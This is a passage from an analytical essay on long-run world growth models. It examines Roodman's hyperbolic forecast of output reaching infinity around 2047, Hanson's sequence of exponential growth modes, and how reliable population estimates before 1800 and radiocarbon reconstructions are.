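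### The date and how much it moves

Starting from actual output in 2019, output reaches infinity by 2047 in half of the model's possible futures. The 95 per cent confidence range for that median date is 2031 to 2063. Like the stated error in the 1960 population forecast, this range shows only how precisely the data determine the date. With Roodman's best parameter estimates, output reaches infinity between 2039 and 2059 in about 90 per cent of futures.

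Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable, but in his model the chance of never reaching it is about 1 in 10^69. This number assumes that the equation holds forever, so we can learn almost nothing from it about the real chance of an explosion.

The date is not very sensitive to errors in the ancient figures. When Roodman multiplied or divided the earliest ones by about 2.7, with smaller changes to later ones, the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. Other choices matter more:

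| Data | B | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| From 10,000 BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From one million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From one million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| From 10,000 BCE, series stopped in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| DeLong's series from 10,000 BCE, stopped in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

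Roodman preferred one figure per decade because yearly figures include short booms and recoveries, which could hide the long-run trend. But he called this preference mild, and using yearly figures makes the date 26 years later.

The rows that use data only up to 2000 give the most reason to doubt the forecast. Adding the next 19 years of data moved the median date from 2031 to 2047, so the predicted explosion came only three years closer over those 19 years. The date predicted from DeLong's series has already passed.

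The model also does badly over the very long run. When Roodman fitted it to the yearly version of the million-year series, it implied a 97.8 per cent chance that output would never take off. Observer selection may explain this, as in Carter's argument about evolution, because only people in a history that took off could write papers about it. Roodman also thinks the model is missing something, such as the way population growth used to absorb gains in income.

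### Testing each date against earlier data

In simulations starting from 10,000 BCE, actual GWP mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated paths. This is weak evidence for the model, because Roodman fitted it to the same GWP figures. In a stricter test for 1820, he fitted the model only to data up to 1700, simulated many paths forward, and compared them with actual GWP in 1820.

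Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though each test included all the earlier figures. The four figures from 1990 onwards were all low compared with the simulations.

If the model were right, the results would be scattered evenly between 0 and 100, without runs of high or low values. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth had broken with the past, and that recent growth had been slower and steadier than earlier history implied.

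This is hard to see on his log-log graph, where the farming and industrial revolutions look like small deviations from a straight line. Those deviations matter more than the overall fit for a forecast of the next 30 years.

### Why producing technology makes growth unstable

The growth equation might seem to be a curve with no economic reasoning behind it, but Roodman showed that it is a special case of standard growth models. He also built a version with separate inputs:

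Y = A · K^0.3 · P^0.3 · H^0.3 · R^0.1.

Here A is technology, K is capital such as machines and buildings, P is population, H is education and skills, and R is natural resources. Roodman first held R fixed.

In the economist Robert Solow's influential model from the 1950s, technology and labour grow at constant rates that the model doesn't explain. Output settles into steady growth only because Solow assumed steady growth in those inputs. In Roodman's model, society instead reinvests some of its output in technology and people as well as capital and skills. This makes steady growth almost impossible. Depending on where they start, the inputs either dwindle or grow faster and faster until they reach infinity.

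He illustrates this with a simpler economy that starts with one unit of each input and one unit of output. In each generation, every input increases by the previous generation's output. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology as well doubles it again. The table extends his example by one generation and adds a version in which technology never improves.

| Generation | Units of each input | Output | Output if technology stays at 1 |
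|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Second | 6 | 36 | 4 |
| Third | 42 | 1,764 | 8 |

Without better technology, output doubles every generation, which is ordinary exponential growth, but with better technology it grows 4-fold, then 9-fold, then 49-fold. As in Kremer's model, growth accelerates because everyone can use the same idea at once.

A fuller simulation shows how sensitive such an economy can be to its starting values. Population starts at 1, and technology, capital and skills each start at 0.03117. Output barely changes for a long time, then explodes in about 1800, a date Roodman chose to resemble real history. If those three start at 0.03107 instead, about 0.3 per cent less, the economy never takes off.

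In this model too, growth can explode even if ideas get harder to find. Suppose the return on each dollar of research falls in proportion to 1/A^c, so that a larger c means a faster fall. In Roodman's example, growth can still explode with any c below 9. He estimates from American data since 1930 that c is about 3.

But that limit of 9 assumes that extra output still increases the population. If population grows at a fixed rate instead, the limit under Roodman's stability condition falls to about 1.6. Growth would then be steady with c at 3, so the explosion depends on the link between output and population that the demographic transition broke.

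### When resources run out

Fixed natural resources slow growth in this model but do not prevent the explosion. Roodman then tried resources that production depletes and that renew by 0.1 per cent a year, mainly thanks to sunlight.

At first, the growing stock of resources brings the takeoff forward by about 1,000 years. But as output soars, the economy uses resources much faster than they renew, the stock collapses, and output falls to zero.

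Roodman hopes that this is unrealistic, since people in the model can't respond to shortages by switching to other sources of energy or consuming less. The simulation still shows that a model can produce accelerating growth without output becoming infinite, so rejecting the infinite forecast doesn't require rejecting every model in which growth accelerates.

### Infinity as a sign of instability

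Roodman does not expect infinite output in 2047. His equation assumes that inventions spread instantly, but adoption takes time. It also leaves out the limited flow of usable energy from the Sun and the Earth's interior, and people's ability to change how they invest. Slow adoption alone would rule out infinite output but still allow an enormous boom, and he considers AI the most plausible cause of one.

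Roodman sees the model's projection of infinite output as a sign that an economy whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable. It might surge, collapse, or do some of both. He thinks forecasters who expect growth to settle at a modest rate underestimate this instability.

That claim is more reasonable than predicting a date, but it is also harder to test, because either a boom or a collapse would seem to confirm it. The relatively steady growth of the richest countries over the past two centuries is evidence against it. Roodman accepts that the slowdown could be permanent. But he argues that economists have no explanation for steady growth as simple as the one for acceleration, so he does not rule out the steady period being temporary.

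### Growth since 2019

We can also compare the model with more recent years, which Roodman did not use. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes world growth rates adjusted for inflation. According to its *World Economic Outlook* (2025), output fell by 2.7 per cent in 2020, then grew by 6.6, 3.8, 3.5 and 3.3 per cent over the next four years. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) gives growth of 2.9 per cent for 2025. That figure uses market exchange rates, which in 2024 gave a rate 0.4 points lower than the main measure. In October 2026 the IMF forecast growth of 3.1 per cent for 2026 and 3.4 per cent for 2027, according to the Times of Oman's *IMF projects global economic growth of 3.1% in 2026* (2026).

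The table applies these rates to Roodman's 2019 figure and compares the results with a smooth curve that reaches infinity in 2047.

| Year | Curve reaching infinity in 2047 (trillions) | GWP from IMF growth rates (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $74 | $74 |
| 2020 | $79 | $72 |
| 2022 | $90 | $79 |
| 2024 | $105 | $85 |
| 2026 | $124 | about $90 |

Output has grown by about 22 per cent since 2019, compared with 68 per cent on the curve. The curve's growth rate reaches 8.6 per cent in 2026, nearly three times the IMF's forecast. The pandemic caused some of the shortfall, but growth has also been far below the curve in every year since 2022. The World Bank expects the 2020s to be the weakest decade for growth since the 1960s, according to investingLive's *World Bank lifts global growth outlook but warns of weakest decade* (2026).

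These seven years don't refute the model by its own standards, because it allows for large random swings. With Roodman's fitted values, output had roughly a 15 per cent chance of being this low or lower by 2026. If we restart the model from 2026 output without refitting it, the median date moves only to about 2051. But if we start from the actual growth rate of about 3 per cent, output is still about 60 years from reaching infinity, as it was in 2019. The date will become one year later for every year that growth stays at 3 per cent.

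## Hanson's model of separate growth modes

Roodman's equation underestimates growth in the nineteenth century and overestimates it since 1990. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) instead models growth as staying near one rate for a very long time and then moving to a much faster one. Hanson divides the past two million years into three growth modes (hunting, farming and industry), each with its own typical doubling time, and uses the differences between them to estimate how fast the next mode might grow. In his preferred version, the world economy would then double about every two weeks.

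Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, revised the paper several times up to October 2000. The numbers below are from the May 2000 revision unless another date is given.

### Two million years in 54 numbers

Roodman credits Hanson as the first to study output rather than population over such a long period. Most of Hanson's 54 data points came from DeLong (1998), who converted population estimates into output by assuming that output per person in poor societies was linked to their population growth. Hanson kept DeLong's fourfold adjustment for new goods since 1800, which DeLong admitted was somewhat arbitrary and Roodman later rejected.

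For the time before 10,000 BCE, Hanson replaced DeLong's figures, which relied on a single source from 1960, with two newer estimates. Genetic evidence suggested about 10,000 people two million years ago, and another study suggested about half a million at some point between 1 million and 500,000 BCE. The doubling time for hunting depends almost entirely on these figures. Growth from 10,000 people to 4 million by 10,000 BCE is a 400-fold increase, or 8.6 doublings in two million years, which gives a doubling time of about 230,000 years. The genetic evidence does not establish that growth was steady over that period, since the geneticists found only that they could not reject exponential growth.

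The start of farming is uncertain too. When DeLong reprinted his estimates in Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present [1998]* (2014), he noted that long-run population estimates mostly agree, except around 5000 BCE, where one authority differs from the rest by a factor of about eight. Farming takes over very close to that date in Hanson's model.

Hanson wanted something to compare with hunting, so he added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode. Since about 550 million years ago, the mass of the largest animal had doubled roughly every 70 million years. Brain size relative to body size, measured as brain volume divided by body volume to the power 2/3, had doubled every 50 million years. The growth rates of the two parts add up:

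1/50 + (2/3)/70 ≈ 1/34,

so the largest brains doubled about every 34 million years, or 16 times in all. Hanson acknowledged that this is not directly comparable with growth in output. He included it because an economy of human-like creatures could not begin until a land animal had hands and a large enough brain. The choice of measure affects the forecast, though. Had he used body mass alone, the earlier mode would have had eight doublings instead of 16.

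### Two ways to join the modes

Hanson first added up several exponentials, each with its own starting size c and doubling time D:

Y(t) = c₁ · 2^(t/D₁) + c₂ · 2^(t/D₂) + …

The fastest-growing term is too small to notice for most of history, but it eventually overtakes the others and sets the growth rate of the whole economy. Three terms gave a visibly poor fit because the change from farming to industry was too gradual for them to match. Four terms fitted well, but Hanson found the extra one hard to interpret. It had a doubling time of 58 years and seemed only to smooth the transition.

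He therefore tried a formula that economists use to combine two inputs, called constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a),

where x is the old part of the economy, y is the new part, and the power a controls how sharply one takes over from the other. With a at 1 this is ordinary addition. With a very large a, output is simply the larger of x and y, so the switch is instant. In general, the growth rate of the whole is a weighted average of the growth rates of its parts, and the weight on the new part is

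w = y^a / (x^a + y^a).

The table shows this weight for the two powers Hanson estimated and for ordinary addition.

| Size of the new part relative to the old | a = 2.4 (hunting to farming) | a = 1 (addition) | a = 0.094 (farming to industry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | almost 0% | 0.1% | 34% |
| 1/10 | 0.4% | 9% | 45% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times | 99.6% | 91% | 55% |
| 1,000 times | almost 100% | 99.9% | 66% |

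With a at 2.4, a new sector a tenth the size of the old one has almost no effect on overall growth, but takes over almost completely by the time it is ten times as large. With a at 0.094, even a tiny new sector speeds growth up, and the old sector still holds it back long after the new one is larger. As a approaches zero, both weights approach one half. (Hanson described the two growth rates as adding up in this case, but the formula averages them.)

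On Hanson's numbers, the weight on farming rose from 10 to 90 per cent in about 2,400 years, or fewer than three of farming's doubling times. For industry, the same change takes about 430 years, or 68 of industry's doubling times. Hanson suggested that farming replaced hunting in so few doubling times because the two competed for the same land and labour. Farming and industry helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and factories made better farm tools.

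| Fit | Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest part | Speed-up over previous mode | Growth attributed to the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | unknown | 16 doublings (of brain size) |
| Sum of four | Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 148 times | 8.7 doublings |
| | Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 267 times | 7.5 |
| | Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 15 times | 3.2 |
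| | Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 4 times | over 6.3 so far |
| Three with CES | Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 152 times | 8.9 |
| | Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 246 times | 7.6 |
| | Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times | over 9.2 so far |

The last row puzzled the programmer Hal Finney, who commented on an earlier draft in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (2000). Finney asked how farming could still be larger than industry until about 2020, given that so few people in rich countries were farmers, and how industry could already have produced nine doublings. The formula explains the second puzzle. With *a* = 0.094, two parts of size 1 give a combined output of about 1,600, so the new part can multiply output many times over while it is still the smaller part.

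The first puzzle is harder to resolve. Hanson accepted that much of the non-farming economy would have to count as "old", and looked for something else that had been growing at the new rate before the transition. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, and the number of American engineers every 10 years. He suggested, "though only weakly", that the new mode might be the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists, which would make "industry" a misleading name for it.

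### What the close fit is worth

The sum of four exponentials had an average error of 1.8 per cent, and the CES version 1.7 per cent. The best hyperbola had an average error of 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004. Most of the sum's error came from rises and falls lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years, which the model leaves out.

This is a large difference, but the comparison favours Hanson's curves because each has eight adjustable numbers, while a simple hyperbola has three, and Hanson made no correction for this. In the comments on Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that a model with more adjustable numbers spreads its probability over more possible histories, so any particular set of three exponentials starts out less likely than a particular simpler curve and needs a good fit to make up for that. Roodman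 adds in the same discussion that Hanson gave no explicit account of the errors, so there is no rigorous way to decide how much better one curve is than another.

Population estimates for most of the past 12,000 years could easily be wrong by 20 per cent, so a fitting error of less than 2 per cent mainly shows that the curve is flexible enough to follow the estimates.

A further problem is that Hanson's two versions fit the data about equally well but give different forecasts. The total squared error of the CES version is only 8.5 per cent smaller, which is too little to justify choosing between them, yet industry doubles every 15 years in one version and every 6.3 years in the other.

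### From past modes to the next one

To forecast, Hanson assumed that two numbers vary randomly from one transition to the next, each following a fixed distribution. The first is how many times faster the new mode grows than the old one, and the second is how much the economy grows before the next mode arrives. Past values are then samples from the same distributions as future ones.

In the CES version, industry doubles every 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks. Dividing this by the three past speed-ups gives the next doubling time:

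329 / 246 ≈ 1.3 weeks, 329 / 152 ≈ 2.2 weeks and 329 / 144 ≈ 2.3 weeks.

Hanson's own figures, from unrounded data, are 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. The model that sums four exponentials starts from a doubling time of 15 years, and two of its past speed-ups are much smaller, so its range of estimates is far wider.

| | Sum of four exponentials | Three exponentials with CES |
|---|---|---|
| Next doubling time | 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |
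| Date, if output grows as much as in an earlier economic mode | 1963, 2032 or 2066 | 1976 or 1996 |
| Date, if output grows as much as brains did | 2162 | 2072 |
| Date, counting only the new part's own doublings after it becomes the largest | none given | 2067 or 2075; 2120 from brains |

The date 2066 looks too late. It is based on the number of doublings in the hunting era, which had only 1.2 more than the farming era, the basis for the 2032 date. At about 15 years per doubling, that difference would put the transition in the early 2050s.

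Three samples are too few to justify Hanson's description of the CES result as "a remarkably precise estimate", even on his own assumptions. If all the speed-ups are independent draws from one distribution, the fourth is equally likely to have any rank among the four, so it has only a 50 per cent chance of falling between the lowest and highest of the first three. One of the three also compares the growth of brains with the growth of a population, so it's doubtful that they all come from the same distribution.

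The precise forecast also appeared late in the paper's history. When Hanson proposed the idea in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he gave a doubling time between one month and four years and expected the transition within about 50 years. The draft that Finney read in March 2000 still used the older prehistoric data. Its CES fit had two modes before farming, with doubling times of 1,367,000 and 130,000 years, so one of its speed-ups was only about elevenfold, implying a next doubling time of about seven months. In April, Hanson announced that he had replaced the prehistoric data and added brains, and the forecast became "weeks, not years". The figures for farming and industry had barely changed between the drafts, so the narrow range came from the earlier parts of the record, which he knew least about.

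In the later abstract of *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, Hanson says the evidence only weakly suggests a new growth mode with a doubling time of "days, not years". Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, quotes a doubling time of "roughly two weeks or less" from the later text. He finds the extrapolation reasonable as a best guess, but sees no strong reason to expect the timing or speed of growth modes to follow a regular pattern.

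Hanson repeated the argument for a wider audience in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008). He used a 15-year doubling time for industry and past speed-ups of 60 to 250 times, and concluded that the economy would soon double in "somewhere from a week to a month". Those inputs give three weeks to three months. A 6.3-year doubling time would give roughly a week to a month, so he seems to have mixed the two fits. He also counted nine doublings for hunting, seven for farming and ten so far for industry, which made the next transition "already overdue". If industry lasted for 16 doublings, as brain growth had, he expected the transition around 2075, but six more doublings of 15 years each would have taken until about 2098. The published article opened by saying he expected a change more dramatic than the farming and industrial revolutions. Hanson wrote on his blog that this was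 a bit too bold, and that his last draft had said only that the change "may" come and would be "just as dramatic".

If the next mode doubled every 2.3 weeks and took over as gradually as industry did, its weight would still go from 10 to 90 per cent in about three years. In Hanson's illustration, the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040.

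Hanson's method can project more than one new mode. If each mode lasts for eight doublings and is 150 times as fast as the one before, a mode with a doubling time of two weeks would last 16 weeks, the next would last about 18 hours, and infinitely many more would fit into the following few minutes. As Roodman points out, a series of exponential modes can therefore reach infinity at a finite date, just as a hyperbola does. Hanson did not expect this, because he thought growth would run into physical limits within a few decades at most, even if the next mode doubled only every two years.

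### Growth since 2000

Hanson tested his curves by fitting them to data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts with actual growth in the twentieth century. The sum of four exponentials gave a 35-fold increase in output between 1900 and 2000, close to the 37-fold increase in his data. The CES version, which he preferred, gave only a 22-fold increase, mainly because it put the transition to industry in 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of industry's doubling time changed only from 6.4 to 6.3 years, so Hanson concluded that his growth rates were more reliable than his dates.

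The years since 2000 are a better test, because Hanson had no data from them when he fitted the models. With his fitted values, growth in the CES version rises slowly as industry gains weight, from 5.0 per cent a year in 2000 to 5.7 per cent in 2026, while growth in the sum of exponentials stays close to 4.6 per cent.

| | Output in 2026 as a multiple of 2000 | Growth in 2026 | Doubling time at that rate |
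|---|---|---|---|
| Three exponentials with CES | 4.0 | 5.7% | 12 years |
| Sum of four exponentials | 3.3 | 4.6% | 15 years |
| Actual, from Roodman's series and IMF growth rates | about 2.4 | 3.1% (forecast) | 23 years |

The comparison is slightly unfair to Hanson because his data included DeLong's adjustment for new goods. That adjustment is a factor of four, which adds about 0.7 percentage points of growth a year when spread evenly over two centuries. If the same adjustment applied after 2000, output would have grown about 2.9-fold, which is still less than either curve implies.

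The direction of change counts against the CES version more than the size of the gap does. World output took 19 years to double after 2000, according to Roodman, and would take longer at the rate forecast for 2026. At market exchange rates, growth averaged 2.4 per cent from 2008 to 2017, a rate that doubles output in 29 years, and the IMF projects the same rate for 2031. Hanson observed in 2008 that growth had been relatively steady from 1950 to 2003, with little sign of recent acceleration, but in his CES fit it rises from 3.7 to 5.1 per cent over those years.

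Twenty-five years of slow growth could still be one of the long fluctuations that Hanson's model leaves out. Even in the CES version, the economy would not be nine-tenths of the way to its new growth rate until about 2230. But there is currently no evidence that world output is heading towards the six-year doubling time from which the forecast of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks starts. Applying the same speed-ups to the 19-year doubling time after 2000 gives a next doubling time of four to seven weeks.

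Three of the sample dates for the next transition had already passed when Hanson published them, and the earliest one left is 2032. His broader forecast, that a new mode will probably appear within a century, can't be shown to be wrong until about 2100. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a later blog post, Hanson expects a change "within a century or so" to an economy that doubles every month or faster. One reader replied that this was not much of a prediction, since most people would die before they could check it.

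In that post, Hanson tests the model against archaeological evidence instead of recent growth. He argues that if the move from hunting to farming was as smooth as the move from farming to industry, growth should have accelerated gradually from about 100,000 to about 5,000 years ago, with no separate revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. He cites evidence that hunters in South Africa made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought, and that a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan contained objects typical of much later sites.

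These finds count against a sudden revolution, but they fit a single accelerating curve as well as they fit separate modes. The test also relies on an assumption that Hanson's paper contradicts, since in the paper the change to farming was sharp (a power of 2.4) and the change to industry was gradual (0.094). Early farming sites and population records are more direct evidence of whether growth came in separate modes.

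### Why there might be modes at all

If the economy can grow 100 times faster, there must be some reason it didn't do so earlier. Hanson's simplest explanation is a scale threshold, where some ways of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Alternatively, a larger economy may have more chances to discover a new growth mode, which would also make transitions tend to happen around a particular scale.

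Hanson's *Growth Mode Jump Example* draws on a study in *Science* of how early humans passed on skills. A small, isolated group tends to lose complex skills, much as Kremer suggested for Tasmania. In the study's computer simulations, groups kept such skills only if they had enough contact with one another to copy improvements faster than they forgot them. Genetic estimates suggested that sub-Saharan Africa, Europe and the Middle East had similar population densities when art, ornaments and advanced tools first appeared in each region, though these appeared tens of thousands of years earlier in Africa.

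The example shows how a threshold could work, but it fits Hanson's model poorly. He concedes that it is unclear whether the new skills made the human population grow faster before farming began. If they did, there was another growth mode between hunting and farming. His model leaves out such a mode, and his archaeological test is evidence against one.

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson offered a different explanation, based on investment. In the slow mode, growth is limited by people's reluctance to give up spending now for income later. If technology ever offered high enough returns, growth would instead be limited by how much wealth the world had to invest, and would be much faster. He estimated from past trends that this switch might be about a century and a half away. This account has only two modes, so it doesn't explain why there have already been three.

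Roodman thinks it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and gives significant weight to the possibility that all of them are in the past. But he objects that no simple theory produces such episodes. He wants equations that determine how the economy will change from its current state, as his own equation and Kremer's do. A sum of exponentials instead depends on the date. Roodman notes that such a sum, taken literally, means that the seeds of every economic revolution already existed two million years ago and have been growing at fixed rates ever since. With a 15-year doubling time, the industrial economy would have doubled more than 130,000 times between then and 1903, so it would have had to start at an absurdly small fraction of one person's output.

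Roodman acknowledges that the sum follows from a simple set of equations, in which each sector grows at its own constant rate, unaffected by the others. This can describe a real transition over a short period. Christiano gives the example of foraging and farming. If farming communities grow faster than everyone else, overall growth will jump once they become a large share of the population. He finds this explanation convincing for farming but knows of no comparably good one for industry.

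In both of Hanson's fitted curves, every sector exists from the start and takes over on a date set by its initial size and growth rate, so neither curve contains a threshold. A model with thresholds would need to identify what had to reach a certain level before farming and industry could begin, and measure how close the present economy is to the next such level. Hanson does neither, so his forecast of the next transition depends on the past modes having been similar in length and in how much they sped up growth.

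## What is known about growth before 1800

Kremer, Roodman and Hanson all relied on rough estimates of how many people lived before 1800. The usual estimates show growth speeding up between the start of farming and the industrial revolution, as Kremer's feedback between people and ideas predicts. In *Does economic history point toward a singularity* (2020), Ben Garfinkel compared the evidence for two accounts. In one, growth has accelerated since people began to farm, with ups and downs along the way. In the other, growth stayed slow until something changed in the few centuries around the industrial revolution, which he calls a phase transition. He found almost nothing in the early data to favour steady acceleration, though his main conclusion was that we know very little about growth before the industrial revolution.

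### Where the numbers come from

Most of the figures go back to McEvedy and Jones's 1978 atlas, Kremer's main source. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) traces how its numbers spread. Kremer added United Nations figures from 1920 onwards and the ecologist Edward Deevey's 1960 estimates for dates before 10,000 BCE. Maddison drew heavily on the atlas for all years before 1500, and Roodman's output series uses both Maddison and the atlas. Because these series share a source, their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right.

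Long Now, a foundation that promotes long-term thinking, says the atlas covers nearly every country from 400 BCE onward. Garfinkel traced Kremer's estimates for the previous 9,600 years to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Those years make up about four-fifths of the time between the start of farming and 1800.

McEvedy and Jones admitted that the figures in their population atlas were rough, writing that "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." Ancient China and Rome did hold censuses, as Roodman noted for Open Philanthropy, so some evidence existed. But an ancient historian writing in ACOUP's *Collections* (2023) calls the atlas "mostly built on sand" and complains that social scientists treat its confident tone as a sign of good evidence.

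A more serious problem is that the population estimates may already be based on a theory of growth. Guinnane argues in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* that McEvedy and Jones often worked out a country's population from their view of its economy. Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015) adds that such authors tend to assume exponential growth and choose numbers to match. If so, a smooth curve in the estimates reflects these assumptions rather than actual growth.

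Population estimates are still very uncertain near the end of the period. Book and Sword's *The Population of the Americas in 1492 is Disputed* (2025) gives a 20-fold range of estimates for the Americas. Kremer used 14 million. If the true number was 60 million, world population in 1500 was about a tenth higher than in Roodman's series.

Genetic data probably can't show how fast the population grew either, as Garfinkel accepted. Geneticists estimate effective population size, a measure of genetic diversity that can be far smaller than the number of people alive. As one reader of Garfinkel's review pointed out, this measure can even fall while the population grows, for example when one group wipes out and replaces another. Hanson's doubling time for hunting relies on the same kind of evidence, so it is doubtful too.

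### How one error can remove the acceleration

The average growth rate between two dates is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two populations, divided by the number of years. Roodman's series has 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 168 million in 1 CE and 438 million in 1500. The table shows how the average growth rates change if the middle figure is wrong by a factor of 1.5 and the other two are right.

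| Population in 1 CE | Growth a year, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | Growth a year, 1 CE to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 168 million (as estimated) | 0.037% (doubling in 1,850 years) | 0.064% (1,080 years) |
| 252 million (1.5 times as many) | 0.041% (1,670 years) | 0.037% (1,880 years) |
| 112 million (1.5 times fewer) | 0.033% (2,080 years) | 0.091% (760 years) |

With the standard estimate of the population in 1 CE, growth was 1.7 times as fast from 1 CE to 1500 as from the start of farming to 1 CE. With the higher estimate, the growth rate fell slightly between the two periods, and with the lower one it nearly tripled. An error in the estimate hardly affects the rate for the first period, because it is spread over 10,000 years, but it has a larger effect on the second, which is only 1,500 years long. If the population in 1 CE was about 1.4 times the standard estimate, the growth rate was constant from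 the start of farming to 1500.

Paul Christiano, who defends steady acceleration in the comments on Garfinkel's review, accepts this point and thinks the real error could easily be larger. He had reasoned that the population grew about fivefold between 1 CE and 1700. At that rate it would have grown 13,000-fold in the previous 10,000 years, which is far too much, so earlier growth must have been slower. But if the population only doubled between 1 CE and 1500, that slower rate implies roughly 100-fold growth over those 10,000 years, which is much more plausible.

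Garfinkel also fitted an equation to the standard population figures:

growth rate = a · P^b,

where P is population. Growth is exponential if b is 0 and hyperbolic if b is above 0. In Kremer's simple model, b is 1. Using data from 10,000 BCE to 1700, Garfinkel found that b was between about −0.2 and 0.5, and it was not clearly above 0 until he included data up to about 1750. Giving longer periods more weight did put b above 0 for most end dates, but mainly because of a single data point, the growth between 10,000 and 5,000 BCE.

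Adding modern data doesn't help separate the two accounts. If the population had stayed constant until 1700 and then grown by exactly 2 per cent a year, this method would also give a b above 0, even though the growth rate had risen only once.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel was mostly testing whether b equals 1, when the important question is whether it is above 0. Garfinkel agreed. His range excludes Kremer's value, but it includes constant growth and a hyperbola only slightly weaker than Roodman's (exponent 0.55). He also treated the errors more simply than Roodman does, so Roodman's method might give a different range. Garfinkel puts little weight on the result because he doesn't trust the data.

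### Counting radiocarbon dates

Archaeologists have another way to estimate past populations. People leave behind charcoal, bones and other remains that contain carbon, and larger populations leave more of them. Living things absorb radioactive carbon-14, which decays at a known rate after they die, so a laboratory can estimate the age of each sample. *Population growth as a driver of initial domestication in Eastern North America* sets out how researchers turn these dates into a population curve. The main steps are:

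1. They choose a region, collect its published radiocarbon dates and remove unreliable ones.
2. They convert each date to calendar years. The amount of carbon-14 in the air has varied, so this needs a calibration curve, and the result is a spread of possible years with a probability for each.
3. They add up the probabilities for all the samples. The total is high in years when many samples probably formed.
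4. They correct for material that has rotted or washed away, since older remains are less likely to survive.
5. They fit a growth curve and check which rises and falls are too large to be chance.

The curve shows relative changes in population, not the number of people. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, applied the method to 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado. Their correction for lost material assumes that remains from 6,000 years ago are about 2.4 times as likely to have survived as remains from 13,000 years ago. Without this correction, they would have estimated growth of about 0.05 per cent a year instead of 0.04.

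Calibration can also create false peaks. When Zahid and colleagues simulated 1,000 records from a population that grew smoothly, large spikes tended to appear at particular dates, including about 9,500 and 12,700 years ago. Archaeologists also affect the number of dates by using radiocarbon less systematically for periods with coins or written records. Christiano also worries that people who take up farming may start to leave different kinds of remains. The number of dates could then change without any change in population, just when researchers most want to measure population.

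The method also misses short booms and crashes. *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* (Tallavaara and Jørgensen, 2020) compares archaeological growth rates with those of recent foragers. Most of the recent groups grew by 1 to 2 per cent a year, but archaeological estimates over thousands of years are around 0.04 per cent. At 1 to 3 per cent, 100 people would become billions in under 2,000 years, so fast growth can't have lasted. Tax records show the likely pattern among the Sámi in northern Scandinavia, whose numbers grew by 1 to 3 per cent a year for a time, then collapsed through war or hunger.

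Tallavaara and Jørgensen simulated a population with such cycles, drew 5,000 imaginary radiocarbon dates from it, and found that the resulting curve showed only the average. The average still matters for Kremer's theory, in which population follows the number of people that technology can support. But a warmer or wetter climate can also raise that number, and Tallavaara and Jørgensen think foragers' long-term growth depended on changes in climate.

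### Foragers and early farmers

Zahid and colleagues found that the population of Wyoming and Colorado grew by 0.041 per cent a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, doubling about every 1,700 years. The people there were foragers. The long-term rate was about the same in Europe, where people were farming or starting to farm, and in Australia and North America as a whole. If this is right, farming did not speed up long-term population growth when it first appeared.

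This roughly constant rate looks more like exponential growth than the accelerating growth that Kremer's model predicts. At 0.041 per cent a year, a population grows about 18-fold in 7,000 years. If the growth rate were proportional to population, it would also have risen 18-fold, and even with Roodman's exponent of 0.55 it would have risen almost fivefold. But Zahid and colleagues fitted their curve to the part of the record that looked exponential, which weakens the test. Over the next 3,000 years, the curve for Wyoming and Colorado levelled off and then fell. The test is also weakened because these foragers were a small part of the population whose ideas could have reached them.

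Such slow growth also needs explaining. Zahid and colleagues calculate that 4.11 births per woman would produce growth of 0.04 per cent a year, and 4.15 would double that rate. Something must therefore have kept births and deaths almost equal for thousands of years. They suggest the global climate or human biology, because the rate was similar in such different places.

Other studies did find faster growth after farming arrived. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) found signs of it in both radiocarbon dates and the share of young people's skeletons in prehistoric cemeteries, which rises when women have more children. The findings for and against faster growth are compatible if the booms were brief. *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* reports that most regions had a boom after the first farmers came and a decline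 within a few hundred years, followed by more booms and busts around a rising trend.

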